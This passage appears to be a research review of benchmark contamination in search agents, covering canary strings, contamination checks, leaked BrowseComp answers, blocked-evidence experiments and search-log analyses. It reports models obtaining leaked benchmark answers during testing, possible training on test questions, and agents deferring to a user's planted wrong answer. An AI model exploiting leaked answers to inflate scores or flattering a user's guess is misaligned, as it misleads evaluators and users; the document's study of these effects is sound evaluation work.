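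A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that benchmark builders put in their files. Developers can then filter out any document that contains it, and a model that reproduces the string must have seen it somewhere. BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, popularised the practice. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 both reproduce such strings, and Google relies on other filtering methods. The strings also appear in blog posts about evaluation, so a model can learn one without seeing any test questions. A model can also see test questions without the string, as Han and colleagues found copies of two benchmarks from which the uploaders had removed it.

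The fourth check is a quiz, such as Golchin and Surdeanu's *Data Contamination Quiz* (2025). The tester shows the model a question's original wording among several reworded versions and asks which is the original. With four options, a model that has never seen the question should be right about 25% of the time. A much higher rate suggests the model has seen the question before.

| Check | What it looks for | Leaks it can miss | Result if the model only knows the fact |
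|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram overlap | The benchmark's phrases in the training data | Paraphrases and translations | No match |
| Membership inference | Unusually high probability for the question's text | Reworded copies, text seen rarely | No signal |
| Canary string | The benchmark's marker | Copies without the marker | No signal |
| Wording quiz | Recognition of the original wording | Reworded copies | About chance |

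All four checks test for traces of the benchmark's own text. A model that learned about Ilse Varnholt, the fictional illustrator, from a biography and a library catalogue has no such traces, so it passes every check and still answers the question. But a model trained on a paraphrased copy of the question may also pass, so passing is not evidence of general knowledge.

Closed-book filters have the reverse weakness. *RECON* (2026), a benchmark of agent memory, uses a "contamination filter" that flags a question if at least two of three models answer it correctly without the source documents. The filter catches both leaked answers and ordinary knowledge but cannot distinguish between them.

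### Reworded copies in the training data

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how much the usual filters miss. They used Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public. They converted 1% of its pretraining data and all of its fine-tuning data into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and looked for texts close to benchmark questions. A language model then judged whether the closest matches for two programming benchmarks were equivalent to the questions.

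They found equivalent versions of 78% of the competitive programming problems in CodeForces. They found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic, even though Olmo 3's developers had tried to remove test material and listed ZebraLogic among their own evaluations. They found no duplicates of the murder mysteries in MuSR.

Training on a puzzle did not guarantee a correct answer. Olmo 3's final version solved only 32.9% of the ZebraLogic puzzles, although about half were in its training data. Its score had risen from 28.4% during the training stage that included copies of the puzzles, and Spiesberger and colleagues attribute that rise to the copies. We therefore can't determine how many points a question added just by finding it in the training data.

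The team also fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark's questions and tested it on both halves. On some benchmarks, scores rose by about 20% on both halves, while scores on related benchmarks mostly did not improve. A leak can therefore raise scores on questions that never leaked, at least for puzzles and programming tasks that share a method. This is less likely with browsing questions, because learning who wrote a book on mosses does not help identify an unrelated footballer.

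With browsing questions, it is also harder to tell a leak from general knowledge. A short biography that mentions the moss book, the ship's doctor and the street has almost the same content as a reworded copy of the Varnholt question. Most people would call the biography ordinary training data and the copy a leak, but a model could learn the same association from either. Practice questions that developers generate from web pages to train search agents fall between the two. One of them could teach a model about Varnholt even if nobody had copied the benchmark.

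### How far the scores support the claim

The best evidence that BrowseComp questions can be answered from knowledge alone comes from older models. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, four months before it published BrowseComp, so the published benchmark cannot have been in o1's training data. Yet o1 scored 9.9% in older results from Pang and colleagues, apparently without tools.

That 9.9% is compatible with most of the newer scores. The five models other than MiniMax M2.5 scored roughly 20–25% on BrowseComp-Plus, but each had four attempts, so their average accuracies could be as low as about 5%. General knowledge alone could explain these scores. Models from three developers scored similarly, but this doesn't rule out leaked answers, because developers collect much of their training data from the same web and could all have picked up the same leaked pages.

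The claim is therefore right that models can answer some uncontaminated questions from memory, but the research does not show that contamination contributes only slightly to the measured scores.

*Section 6*, a summary of the capability results in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, interprets a similar result the opposite way, as a sign of limited contamination. That model scored 24.0% on BrowseComp without tools or extended thinking, and 15.1% for short transcripts. The score is close to those of the five models above and by itself doesn't favor either interpretation.

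### What explains MiniMax M2.5's score

MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5% closed-book, 22 points above the average of the other five models and 19 above the next best. It is also the smallest of the six, with 230 billion parameters compared with 744 billion to 1.6 trillion for the others, which suggests that broad knowledge doesn't fully explain its lead. Size is only a rough guide to knowledge, though, because training data and methods also matter.

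MiniMax also does not stand out on other knowledge-heavy questions. It averaged 27.1% on HLE with tools, the lowest of the eleven models in the main *LiveBrowseComp* comparison, although HLE also tests reasoning.

The test settings don't explain the gap either. Differences in reasoning may have helped MiniMax against DeepSeek, but the GLM and Kimi models also reasoned before answering and still scored about 20 points lower than MiniMax. MiniMax's output limit was 8,192 tokens, half of DeepSeek's. Guessing more often could have raised its score, but blind guesses are rarely correct.

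The remaining explanation is specific to BrowseComp or to questions like it. MiniMax's training data may have contained leaked questions and answers, perhaps by accident, or practice questions built from the same web pages. Either would explain a small model's unusually high score on one benchmark better than broad knowledge does. This inference rests on the pattern of scores and does not prove that MiniMax trained on the benchmark.

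A reporting error is also possible. The paper gives MiniMax 44.5% on both the full BrowseComp and the smaller BrowseComp-Plus, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores 20.4% on the first and 22.5% on the second. The match could be chance, but it would be sensible to repeat the test before looking for a deeper cause.

### Tests that could separate the two causes

Paraphrasing the questions is the easiest test to run. A model that memorised the original wording should score lower when the wording changes, while a model that knows the facts should do about as well as before. A drop in score would be good evidence of a leak, but a steady score would be weaker evidence against one, because a model may have learned the link between clues and answer well enough to recognise it in other words.

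New questions about the same facts would be a stronger test. A writer could use the pages behind the Varnholt question to write questions whose answer is her husband, Emil Haske, or her teacher, Pavel Dront. The leaked answer "Ilse Varnholt" would help little, but a model that knew the pages would still have an advantage. Suppose a model scores 45% on the original questions, 43% on paraphrases and 22% on new questions of equal difficulty from the same pages. Most of the gap between 45% and 22% would then probably come from leaked answers, and the remaining 22% from general knowledge. The hard part is matching the difficulty, since a husband may appear on far fewer pages than his wife.

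Anthropic searched its training data for questions from CharXiv, a benchmark about reading scientific charts, and also tested models on rewritten versions of the questions. *Section 6* reports that most of the question-and-answer pairs were in the training data. Claude Mythos Preview scored 83.2% on the originals and 85.1% on rewritten versions that Anthropic had held back, and the other models also did slightly better on the rewritten versions. Memorisation therefore seems to have added little to the scores, unless the rewritten questions were easier. Anthropic left out its results on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images, because many of the images were in the training data and it could not easily make equally difficult replacements.

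With open training data, outsiders could do the same for browsing questions. They could run BrowseComp closed-book on a model such as Olmo 3, search its training data for each question and answer, and compare accuracy on questions with and without a match. They would also need to count how many ordinary pages mention each answer, because a famous person is easier to recall and also more likely to turn up in the search. Building on Spiesberger and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, they could then add a known number of leaked questions and measure how much the score rises. That study covers reasoning and programming, and Anthropic's covers charts, so neither explains the BrowseComp scores.

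### Leaks during the search itself

Search-time leakage cannot have affected the closed-book scores, but it can raise scores when models use tools. In August 2025, Han and colleagues measured this leakage in three Perplexity search agents, using HLE and two other question sets, SimpleQA and GPQA. They recorded every source the agents retrieved and flagged a question if the sources included a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets and models.

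| Question set | Share flagged, across the three agents |
|---|---|
| HLE | 3.36–3.44% |
| SimpleQA | 0.99–1.20% |
| GPQA | 1.90–4.15% |

On HLE, the agents did better on the flagged questions than on the rest, by over 10 points for Sonar Pro and 20 for Sonar Deep Research. Those questions might have been easier, so the researchers blocked Hugging Face and ran them again. Accuracy fell by about 15%. The rerun is much better evidence that the leaks mattered, because it uses the same questions.

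If the 15% means percentage points, a 15-point drop on 3.4% of the questions lowers the overall HLE score by only about half a point. The true effect could be larger, because the check looked only at web addresses and only for one site. When the researchers restricted searches to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell, so later pages on other sites may also have helped. But some of those pages could have been legitimate sources, and the date filter was incomplete. The rates may not apply to other agents, since the Claude, Gemini and OpenAI agents that the team tried almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link.

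Han and colleagues recommended BrowseComp as a better test for search agents, partly because models can answer many questions in sets like SimpleQA from existing knowledge. Nine months later, *LiveBrowseComp* reported the same weakness in BrowseComp.

A suspicious web address in an agent's search results is, on its own, weak evidence that the agent benefited from a leaked answer. Wang and colleagues tested the agent Tongyi DeepResearch on six sets of medical questions in their June 2026 study of search-time contamination. When its search results included an address associated with a benchmark or exam site, it did better on four sets and worse on two. Opening a page that contained the answer had a much clearer effect. On MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions, the agent's working answer was correct 19% of the time just before it found such a page and 79% just after.

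The study reports that leaks inflated scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on 149 HLE questions. That figure is probably too high. It matches the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 for which it retrieved no suspicious address (20.8%). But the two groups contain different questions, and the agent retrieved an explicit answer for only three of the 149. Copied answers could therefore have added at most two points, unless the detector missed some cases.

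Even frequent leaks may add little to a model's score if the model already knows the material. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model obtained some BrowseComp answers during testing. In the multi-agent run, an improved check flagged 11 problems. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, and the model still answered 8 of the 11 correctly. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%, a loss of three answers out of 1,266.

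In the best single-agent run, Anthropic marked the three newly flagged answers wrong without rerunning the problems. This also lowered the score by 0.24 points, but the two corrections rest on different assumptions. If Anthropic had marked all 11 multi-agent answers wrong, that score would have fallen by 0.87 points, to 85.94%. Rerunning the problems gives a fairer estimate of how much the leaks raised the score, although it does not show whether the model found the eight remaining answers by searching or already knew them.

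## Tests with the supporting documents removed

On the live web, researchers can block a website, as Han and colleagues did with Hugging Face, but they cannot remove every page that supports an answer, because nobody has a complete list of them. BrowseComp-Plus replaces the web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents and labels the ones that support each answer, so researchers can swap the search engine or remove documents while keeping the questions the same.

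### How BrowseComp-Plus works

Chen and colleagues started from BrowseComp's 1,266 questions. They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and asked it for web pages that supported the individual clues. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking the pages, marking the passages that proved each clue, and looking for more pages when the evidence was insufficient. After this check, 830 questions had full support.

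Evidence documents are pages that support a clue. Gold documents are evidence documents that also contain the answer, even implicitly. For example, if a question asks how many papers someone has written, that person's publication list is a gold document even if it doesn't state the number.

The collection also needs pages that make searching difficult. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones, ran those through Google and added the pages it returned. These hard negatives look relevant but do not help answer the question. For the fictional illustrator Ilse Varnholt, they might cover other lighthouse fires, other stamp designers and other authors of moss books. The average question has 6.1 evidence documents, of which 2.9 are gold, and 76 hard negatives.

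Such a small collection could make searching unrealistically easy. To test this, Chen and colleagues expanded it to almost 9.8 million documents and retested two agents. Their scores moved by about one to three points, and the better search engine still produced higher scores. But neither agent had scored much above 10% on the smaller collection, so the test provides little evidence about strong agents.

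### How much the search engine matters

Chen and colleagues compared several search engines on the same documents. BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with the query. Qwen3-Embedding-8B compares embeddings, so it can find a page that expresses the same idea in different words. Replacing BM25 with Qwen3-Embedding-8B raised GPT-5's accuracy from 55.9% to 70.1%, with slightly fewer searches per question.

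| Model | No search | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 19.5% | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.4% | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 19.0% | 28.7% |

The search engine can also change how models rank. Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 with BM25 but trails both by about seven points with the better engine.

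GPT-4.1's score depends heavily on how it gets its documents. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B as the retriever, it scored 35.4% when it saw only the opening of each document and 43.6% when it could also open documents in full. When Chen and colleagues gave it all the supporting documents, it scored 93.5%. GPT-4.1 can reason its way to most answers once it has the evidence, so its 35.4% reflects how well it writes queries, how well the search engine ranks pages and how much of each page it sees, as well as what it already knows.

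In the 2026 version of their paper, Chen and colleagues add the scores without search and suggest that o3 and GPT-5 may have been trained on BrowseComp. That is possible, but as with MiniMax M2.5, a high closed-book score is not enough to show it. The selection of questions may also have favoured o3, because o3 proposed the supporting pages and Chen and colleagues dropped questions for which it proposed none.

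### Blocking the evidence

*LiveBrowseComp* used these labels to study what agents do when search works but cannot lead them to the answer. Its search index contained the BrowseComp-Plus documents except for all the evidence and gold documents. Going by the averages above, that removed about 5,000 documents, or 5% of the collection. Six models each attempted the questions four times, searching the remaining documents as usual. The standard prompt did not mention that anything was missing. An agent that reached 250 steps or filled its context was told to give a final answer.

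The researchers compared each model's pass@4 with its closed-book score on the same benchmark.

| Model | Closed-book | Evidence blocked | Share of closed-book score left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% | 35% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% | 40% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% | 18% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% | 14% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% | 31% |
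| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% | 24% |

Every model scored lower with a search engine that lacked the supporting documents than with no search engine. The average still fell from 22.5% to 5.8% across the five models other than MiniMax M2.5, which had an unusually high closed-book score.

The true loss of remembered answers may be even larger. Chen and colleagues warn that the collection may contain unlabelled supporting documents, so agents may have found a few of their correct answers in the remaining pages.

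### What the collapse rules out

*LiveBrowseComp* concludes that search behaves "more like a confirmation channel for internally generated hypotheses" than a way to discover evidence. On this view, an agent thinks of a candidate answer, searches for support, finds none and settles on a different answer.

The scores fit that account, but they would also fit an agent that makes no use of its memory.

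| How the agent works | Expected score with evidence blocked |
|---|---|
| It answers from memory, whatever the search returns | Close to its closed-book score |
| It guesses from memory and answers only if a document confirms the guess | Near zero |
| It ignores its memory and follows the documents | Near zero |

The agent's performance would not have collapsed if it had relied purely on memory, so the experiment is good evidence against the first description. Researchers need to look at the agent's queries to distinguish between the other two.

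The result also limits how much answering from memory alone can add to a score. Removing documents makes no difference to an agent that answers without reading any, so such answers can account for at most 2.3% to 9.4% of the questions, depending on the model, even with four attempts at each. These agents scored around 60% or more on BrowseComp with search, so most of their correct answers did not come from memory alone. Memory could still have helped a great deal by suggesting what to search for.

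The researchers also argue that a robust agent should keep a plausible answer when search finds no support for it, so they count it as a weakness that the agents gave up correct guesses. But most unsupported guesses are unreliable, and a user may prefer an agent that admits it found nothing. An agent could serve both purposes by giving its guess and labelling it unconfirmed.

### Other explanations for the drop

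The closed-book prompt encouraged models to guess, while the standard search prompt told agents to cross-check sources, note uncertainty and "avoid unsupported speculation". An agent that follows the search prompt and finds no support has good reason not to give an answer. The grader marks a missing answer as wrong, and the researchers did not report refusals separately.

Refusals would have to be very common to explain the whole drop to 8.0%. If MiniMax had the same chance of success on every question, it would have to refuse about 85% of the time and otherwise guess as well as before. If it always got some questions right and the rest wrong, it would have to refuse about 95% of the time.

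The Kimi models kept the smallest share of their closed-book scores. The wording of the standard prompt also cannot explain this result, because these models used a different prompt based on their developer's guidance. That prompt may have discouraged guessing too, but the paper does not include it.

Hard negatives could have misled the agents. Suppose an agent remembers Ilse Varnholt but cannot find a page about her. It may come across another illustrator who wrote about mosses and married a doctor, and switch to that name. It would then give a confident wrong answer instead of refusing.

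Agents might also lose track of a correct first guess during a long search, since their context could hold up to 256,000 tokens, enough for dozens of unhelpful pages. Agents that ran out of context were told to answer "based on all the information you have gathered so far", which they may have taken to exclude what they remembered from training.

### Counting refusals and wrong answers separately

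Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026), in *DeepStress*, recorded how agents fail when the evidence is bad. They replaced the search engine with a language model that wrote one document for each query, so they could control whether the document was relevant, whether it was true and whether its source looked credible. They tested 12 agents on 200 questions each from HotpotQA and BrowseComp-Plus, with up to 100 tool calls per question.

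These are the average outcomes when every document was irrelevant or every document was false:

| Outcome | HotpotQA, irrelevant | HotpotQA, false | BrowseComp-Plus, irrelevant | BrowseComp-Plus, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 35.0% | 33.8% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Wrong | 29.2% | 43.7% | 30.2% | 41.3% |
| Abstained | 15.4% | 11.0% | 32.4% | 33.5% |
| Ran out of tool calls | 10.0% | 6.0% | 21.2% | 13.1% |
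| No properly marked answer | 10.5% | 5.5% | 15.9% | 11.7% |

On BrowseComp-Plus, agents given irrelevant documents answered wrongly in 30% of runs and gave no usable answer in another 69%. Missing answers could also have lowered the blocked scores in *LiveBrowseComp*. But 69% is below the 85–95% needed to explain all of MiniMax's drop, and *LiveBrowseComp*'s instruction to give a final answer should have turned some unfinished runs into guesses. Missing answers therefore probably explain only part of that drop.

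Agents varied widely around these averages. When given irrelevant documents, Search-R1, a small model trained to search, answered incorrectly in 79% of runs across both benchmarks and never abstained. GPT-5 mini at high reasoning effort answered incorrectly in only 5% of runs but ran out of tool calls in 70%.

The near-zero scores on BrowseComp-Plus do not reproduce the collapse, because these agents could answer almost no questions from memory to begin with. The best of them scored 2% closed-book. Rousseau and colleagues write that models cannot answer BrowseComp-Plus questions without supporting documents, which is true of the small models they tested but not of GPT-5, which scored 26.2% without them.

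HotpotQA offers a better comparison. The 11 agents with a closed-book score averaged 44%, and the full set of 12 averaged about 34% when given irrelevant or false documents. Agents thus kept roughly three-quarters of their closed-book accuracy, compared with about a quarter in *LiveBrowseComp*. A likely reason is that agents are more confident in their HotpotQA answers, which draw on Wikipedia facts that a model may know well, whereas closed-book answers to BrowseComp questions are often uncertain guesses.

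The results for GPT-5 mini also suggest that long searches can stop an agent from giving answers it would get right without searching. At low effort, the model scored 61% on HotpotQA without search and about the same with irrelevant documents. At high effort, it scored 69% without search but at most 48% with irrelevant documents, because so many runs hit the limit. Those runs ended without a final answer, so they do not show that the agent had dropped its original guess.

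Rousseau and colleagues propose a scoring rule that rewards caution when the evidence is poor. Each run earns:

- 1 if the answer is correct
- 1 − ρ if the agent abstains or runs out of tool calls
- 0 if the answer is wrong or the agent fails to mark one properly

Here ρ is the share of trustworthy documents times the share of relevant ones times the share of factually correct ones. If no document is relevant, ρ is 0 and a refusal earns full credit. When one of the three qualities was absent, GPT-5 mini at high effort scored highest of the 12 agents, at 0.96, although it answered only 27% of the questions correctly. Under *LiveBrowseComp*'s grading, the same behaviour would look like a sharp drop in performance.

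### When documents contradict a model's memory

Some researchers go further than removing the evidence and give models documents that support a different answer. *FIDES* (2026), a paper on making models follow retrieved text, edits a passage so that it points to, say, Anthony Eden instead of Winston Churchill. It keeps a question only if the model answers it correctly without any document, since otherwise the passage would have no remembered answer to contradict. The most common reason for rejecting a case, at 38%, was that the model lacked this prior knowledge.

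Studies disagree widely about whether models follow the supplied text or their memory when the two conflict. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two of these studies. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues swapped names in a passage, and models kept their remembered answer 47% of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues used fluently written counter-evidence, and models followed it 96% of the time. The paper attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence. Quantity seems to matter too, because in another experiment the paper cites, models that read 50 to 100 passages answered from memory less than 3.6% of the time.

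Contradictory text can also override parametric knowledge in newer models. The same paper reports that GPT-5.2's accuracy on tasks that require this knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the model was given plausible text that contradicted what it had learned.

*Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems* (2026), however, cites studies in which large models relied too heavily on their parametric knowledge and rejected documents that contradicted it. In *DeepStress*, GPT-5 mini at medium effort still answered 60% of the HotpotQA questions correctly when every document was false, compared with 66% without search. False documents affected Search-R1 more, lowering its accuracy from 32% to at most 21%.

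Agents can also ignore correct documents. In *The Library Theorem* (2026), a study of how agents use organised stores of information, agents had to look up values on pages. When the pages held encyclopedia content, the model often answered from memory instead, and in one setting most runs never opened a page. The model did not do this with content it could not already know.

Models therefore tend to keep well-memorized answers but switch when the opposing text is fluent, plausible or plentiful. An agent that has only a weak guess at a BrowseComp answer and reads many real web pages is likely to switch, so hard negatives could plausibly have pulled agents away from correct answers. The comparison is imperfect because an edited passage states a rival answer outright, while a hard negative usually matches only some of the clues.

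### Controls that would separate the explanations

*Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) examines how agents react when a search tool declines to return results, but its design would also help detect parametric-knowledge shortcuts. The study removed the supporting Wikipedia articles for 257 questions from Natural Questions and 300 from HotpotQA. It used only questions for which none of the other top 50 passages contained the answer, and confirmed that no passage the agents received did either, so any correct answer must have come from memory.

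They also ran agents with and without an instruction to answer "unknown" when they lacked evidence, and counted correct answers, wrong answers, abstentions and missing answers separately. The documents stay the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of the instruction.

The blocked experiment on BrowseComp-Plus could use similar controls:

| Change | Explanation it tests | Result that would support the explanation |
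|---|---|---|
| Give both tests the same instruction to make a best guess | The prompts differ | The blocked score rises towards the closed-book score |
| Replace hard negatives with random pages | Similar-looking pages mislead agents | Agents give fewer wrong answers |
| Limit searches to 5, 25 or 250 steps | Long searches crowd out the first guess | The score falls as the limit rises |
| Record a guess before the first search | Agents abandon correct guesses | Correct first guesses are missing from the final answers |

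The first change would be the most informative. If the average blocked score rose from 6% to around 26%, the agents must have kept their correct guesses but withheld them. If the score stayed near 6%, searching must have led the agents to drop those guesses, and the other three changes could help show how. Recording a first guess might make an agent more likely to keep it, so researchers should record it in only some runs and compare the final scores.

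## What search logs show about where queries come from

An agent that guesses from memory and an agent that only follows documents can both score near zero when the supporting documents are missing. Their search logs should still differ, because only the first should search for names it hasn't read on any page. A full log contains the queries, the results and the model's reasoning between them, so researchers can check where a name first appears.

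### Tracing a query to its source

*LiveBrowseComp* classifies search queries on BrowseComp-Plus by where their key information first appeared. A query is model-originated if that information first appeared in the model's own reasoning, and retrieval-originated if it first appeared in retrieved text.

Four queries from an imagined search for Ilse Varnholt, the fictional illustrator, show how the rule works:

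| Query | First appearance of the key information | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour town lighthouse fire 1870s | The question | Unclear |
| Pavel Dront pupils | A stamp catalogue the agent opened | Retrieval-originated |
| Art school archives student registers | The model's reasoning | Model-originated |
| Ilse Varnholt moss book | The model's reasoning | Model-originated |

For every model in the study, more than half of the queries originated with the model itself, and the share rose above 60% in later rounds. The researchers conclude that agents mostly search from their own hypotheses and seldom follow up on leads in the search results.

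The last two rows of the table show why this figure is hard to interpret. The rule puts the fourth query, which depends on remembering the answer, in the same category as the third, which depends only on knowing that art schools keep registers, something that would occur to any experienced researcher. The rule may also count deductions from a page as the model's own knowledge. If a page gives the years when Dront taught and the agent works out when the pupils were probably born, the birth years first appear in the agent's reasoning, although it derived them from the page.

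The rule can also miss the use of memory. If a search returns a list of forty illustrators and the agent picks Varnholt because it remembers the moss book, the rule still counts the next query as retrieval-originated, because her name first appeared in a search result.

The rise in later rounds may reflect failed searches more than memory, because an agent with no useful leads has little to follow except its own ideas. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that unsuccessful searches on BrowseComp-Plus were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as successful ones, so later rounds probably contain more searches that were going badly.

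*LiveBrowseComp* gives no coding instructions and no measure of agreement between coders. It also gives no figure for human searchers, so we can't tell whether 60% is high. If we applied the same rule to questions about events after the models' training cutoffs and the share stayed above half, most model-originated queries could not be coming from remembered answers.

### Counting words instead of queries

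Ning, Long and colleagues (2026) trace individual words in *Agentic Search in the Wild*. They analysed 14.44 million requests that outside agents sent to DeepResearchGym, a research search service, between June and December 2025. For each query after the first in a session, they took the words that were not in the previous query and checked whether earlier results contained them:

term adoption rate = new words found in earlier results / all new words

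The average was 54%, or 49% counting only the most recent results. The rate was highest when an agent narrowed its query (78%) or moved to another aspect of the topic (70%), and lowest when it nearly repeated a query (21%).

The average understates how often new words match earlier results, because a query with no new words scores zero. Near-repeats made up 32% of the steps, and without them the average is about 70%.

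This result and the *LiveBrowseComp* result can both be true, although they look like opposites. Suppose an agent reads several pages about mosses, then adds five new words to its query: "Ilse", "Varnholt", "moss", "illustrator" and "biography". If the last three appeared on those pages, the term adoption rate is 60%, even though the name that matters came from the model.

A match also does not show that the agent took the word from the page. Common words appear in many results by chance, and the logs do not include the model's reasoning, so they cannot rule out that it thought of the word before reading it. The measure also misses cases where an agent rephrases what it read, for example by searching for "doctor" after reading "physician".

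The tasks differ as well. About 89% of the sessions that Ning and colleagues classified were simple fact-finding, with four queries on average. Agents may well follow results more closely on such tasks than on BrowseComp questions, where the early results are often unhelpful.

### Whether agents use the evidence they find

*LiveBrowseComp* also measures how often models used evidence supporting the answer after a search returned it. Evidence counted as used if it appeared in the model's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds. The rate was 32.2% for DeepSeek v3.2, 31.5% for Kimi K2.5, 30.8% for MiniMax M2.5 and 24.7% for GLM 5.1. The paper takes this as a sign that agents often fail to change the direction of their search in response to evidence.

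Liu and colleagues give reason to doubt that agents waste two-thirds of what they find. They ran six agents on all 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions with the same tools and search engine, and recorded whether each agent retrieved a gold document, one from which it could derive the answer. On 366 questions, some agents retrieved a gold document and others did not. On these questions, agents that retrieved one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those that didn't.

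Repeated results could explain much of the difference. In Liu and colleagues' logs, 20–29% of searches returned only supporting documents that the agent had already seen, while 6–23% returned any new ones. For example, an agent might find the polar expedition's crew list in round 4, use it in round 5, and then get the same list again in rounds 10, 15 and 20. If the coder counts each appearance, the use rate is 25%, even though the agent used the list immediately.

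Agents don't always use the evidence they retrieve. They had retrieved a gold document for 36–52% of the questions they failed, depending on the agent. Some of those failures were runs that ended without an answer, and others may be grading errors, since some answers differed from the key only in formatting.

The 2.2% figure shows that agents rarely succeed from memory alone, as the evidence-blocked scores also suggest. But memory may still have helped in the successful searches. An agent that remembers Varnholt's name can search for it, retrieve her biography and count as having found the evidence. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot separate skill at writing queries from the use of prior knowledge.

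### Very short searches

A short search can also suggest that an agent already suspected the answer, since it may then need only one or two searches to confirm it. *LiveBrowseComp* reports a pronounced cluster of BrowseComp questions that agents resolved in very few turns. On the paper's own questions about recent facts, that cluster largely disappears, and the distribution of turns has a single peak at a higher number.

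We would expect this if memory had been shortening the searches, but it could have other causes. Successful searches tend to be shorter, whatever the reason for their success. When Liu and colleagues compared agents on the same question, those that answered correctly made 14 fewer searches on average. Agents succeed less often on the recent questions, so short searches would probably be rarer there even if memory played no part.

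Search-time leakage could also produce short searches on BrowseComp. So could differences in difficulty, although human testers took about the same time on both sets.

The researchers could test the memory explanation with data they probably already have. If that explanation is right, the questions an agent resolved in a few turns should mostly be ones the same model answered closed-book.

### Planting a wrong answer before the search

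Logs show what an agent did, but not what it would have done without its initial guess. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026, Amazon Web Services) tested the effect of such a guess by giving agents a hypothesis before the search and comparing the results with those of searches that started without one.

This test uses 200 small fictional worlds built for the purpose, each with a question and at most a few dozen very short documents. One question asks who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. Three documents based on first-hand records from the time support the correct answer, Dagny Vantiel. Three later records name Maren Corvane instead, and the other documents are unrelated. The agent has eight actions and can use each to run a keyword search or open a document.

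In the main comparison, the agent received either the question alone or the question with a note from the user, who thought the answer was Maren Corvane but was unsure and asked the agent to check. Everything else stayed the same. Xiao and Yu recorded whether the agent's searches returned a document supporting Vantiel, whether the agent opened one, and what it answered.

They tested ten models but excluded Claude Fable 5 from this comparison because it often returned empty responses, and did so at different rates in the two conditions. For the other nine, the table shows the drop in percentage points caused by the wrong suggestion. Negative numbers are increases.

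| Model | Correct answers | Runs that found opposing evidence | Runs that opened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
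| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 |

The models failed at different points. The two GPT models mostly stopped finding the opposing documents. Qwen3-Next usually still found them but opened them much less often. MiniMax, GLM-5 and Haiku opened them nearly as often as before but gave more wrong answers. After opening opposing evidence, MiniMax gave the planted answer in 45% of runs, compared with 23% when nobody had suggested it. The last three models in the table showed no detectable harm.

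Telling agents to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis raised accuracy by 40 points for Sol, 30 each for Luna and GLM-5, and 23 for Qwen3-Next. GLM-5 improved even though it opened opposing documents hardly more often than before. MiniMax opened them more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points.

Xiao and Yu point out several confounds. The hypothesis came from a user, so an agent may have accepted it out of trust or a tendency to please. The search engine matched keywords, so queries containing the planted name returned documents that mention it. The share of Luna's queries containing that name rose from 14% to 79% with the suggestion, but Luna may have been checking the claim as the user asked, without favoring it. Search results also showed short excerpts, so an agent could see part of the opposing evidence without opening the document.

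The figures for MiniMax's planted answers are also approximate because they count any wrong response containing the planted name, even if the agent mentioned it only in passing. An inspection of 155 responses from this and a related experiment found 20 such errors, none in runs where the agent had opened the opposing evidence.

In the condition closest to guessing from memory, the agent stated its own hypothesis before searching. Accuracy changed by −6.0 to +9.5 points, and only GLM-5's 9.5-point gain was large enough to detect. But the names were fictional, so the models had no memorized answers to draw on and probably favored their guesses only weakly. A better test would use real questions to which a model consistently gives the same wrong answer closed-book, and measure how often searching corrects it.

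### WebDetective's masked Wikipedia

*Demystifying Deep Search* instead tests what each model knows about the steps of a search. Its WebDetective benchmark has 200 hint-free questions and runs on a modified copy of Wikipedia.

The builders began with a question, such as who Kane Cornes's father is, and removed the direct link between Kane and his father, Graham. They then found the shortest remaining route through Wikipedia's links, which goes from Kane to his brother Chad, to Chad's stepmother Nicole, and to her husband Graham. They masked names so that an agent can discover each page only after visiting the one before it. An agent that remembers the answer can still give it, but cannot go straight to Graham's page to confirm it.

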